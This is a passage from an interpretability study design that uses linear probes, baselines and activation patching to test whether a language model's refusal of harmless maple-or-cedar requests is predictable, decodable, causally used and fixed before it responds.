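**Prompts.** Each prompt starts with a harmless request, such as "Tell me three facts about maple wood", or the same request about cedar. A rule follows, either "Try to refuse requests about maple and answer requests about cedar" or the same rule with the verbs swapped. Every prompt ends with the sentence "Now reply to the request above" and the template's closing tokens. Forty word pairs with five requests each give 200 sets of four prompts, or 800 prompts in total. Because the request comes before the rule, the model's states at the request must be identical under both rules, so any difference there would reveal a mistake.

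The model answers each prompt 50 times, and a judge labels the complete responses. The instruction to refuse includes the words "try to" so that the model will sometimes ignore it. Suppose the model mostly refuses 240 of the 400 prompts with this instruction and mostly answers the other 160. The instruction is the same in both groups, so a probe that separates them must be detecting something other than the instruction.

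The researcher uses 30 of the word pairs to train a linear probe at the pre-response position to predict refusals and to choose its layer, then tests the probe once on the other ten. A second language model, trained on the same prompts and labels, serves as the text baseline. Another baseline uses only the probabilities of common refusal openings, to check for the first-word problem. Shuffled labels show how well the probe can do by chance, and a probe for the rule's verdict serves as a positive control.

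The researcher patches the state only at the pre-response position, using the three donors described above and sets where the model nearly always follows both rules. The researcher runs each patch twice, once letting the model respond freely and once forcing it to open with "I have read your request," and does the same without a patch. Another patch replaces only the state's component along the intention direction. As a control, the researcher pushes the state equally far along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

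The researcher writes down in advance which results would support each claim. The thresholds here are examples.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | On new word pairs, the text baseline comes within two points of the accuracy ceiling from repeated sampling | The baseline does no better than always guessing the more common outcome |
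| Decodable | Among new prompts that say to refuse, the probe ranks refusals above answers with an AUROC of at least 0.75 | The AUROC is near 0.5 in this group, although the positive control succeeds |
| Used | The three donors produce the pattern for a decision, and the intention component changes the refusal rate by at least 10 points more than its control | The patches change nothing, or follow the word or the rule |
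| Fixed | The model refuses a prompt in all of 300 samples, and in at least 95% of continuations from each opening sentence it wrote itself | Some of its own openings lead mostly to answers |

The fourth claim needs more samples because even if the model refuses 50 times out of 50, its chance of answering could still be as high as 5.8%. If it refuses 300 times out of 300, that upper limit falls to 1%.

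The forced opening affects how to interpret the third claim. If the patch's effect disappears after the forced opening "I have read your request", it came through the first words. If the effect survives, it came through the stored keys and values. If the patch has no effect with or without the forced opening, but the model still refuses all 300 times, the outcome is fixed but doesn't depend on the patched state. The model probably uses the request and the rule again while it writes.
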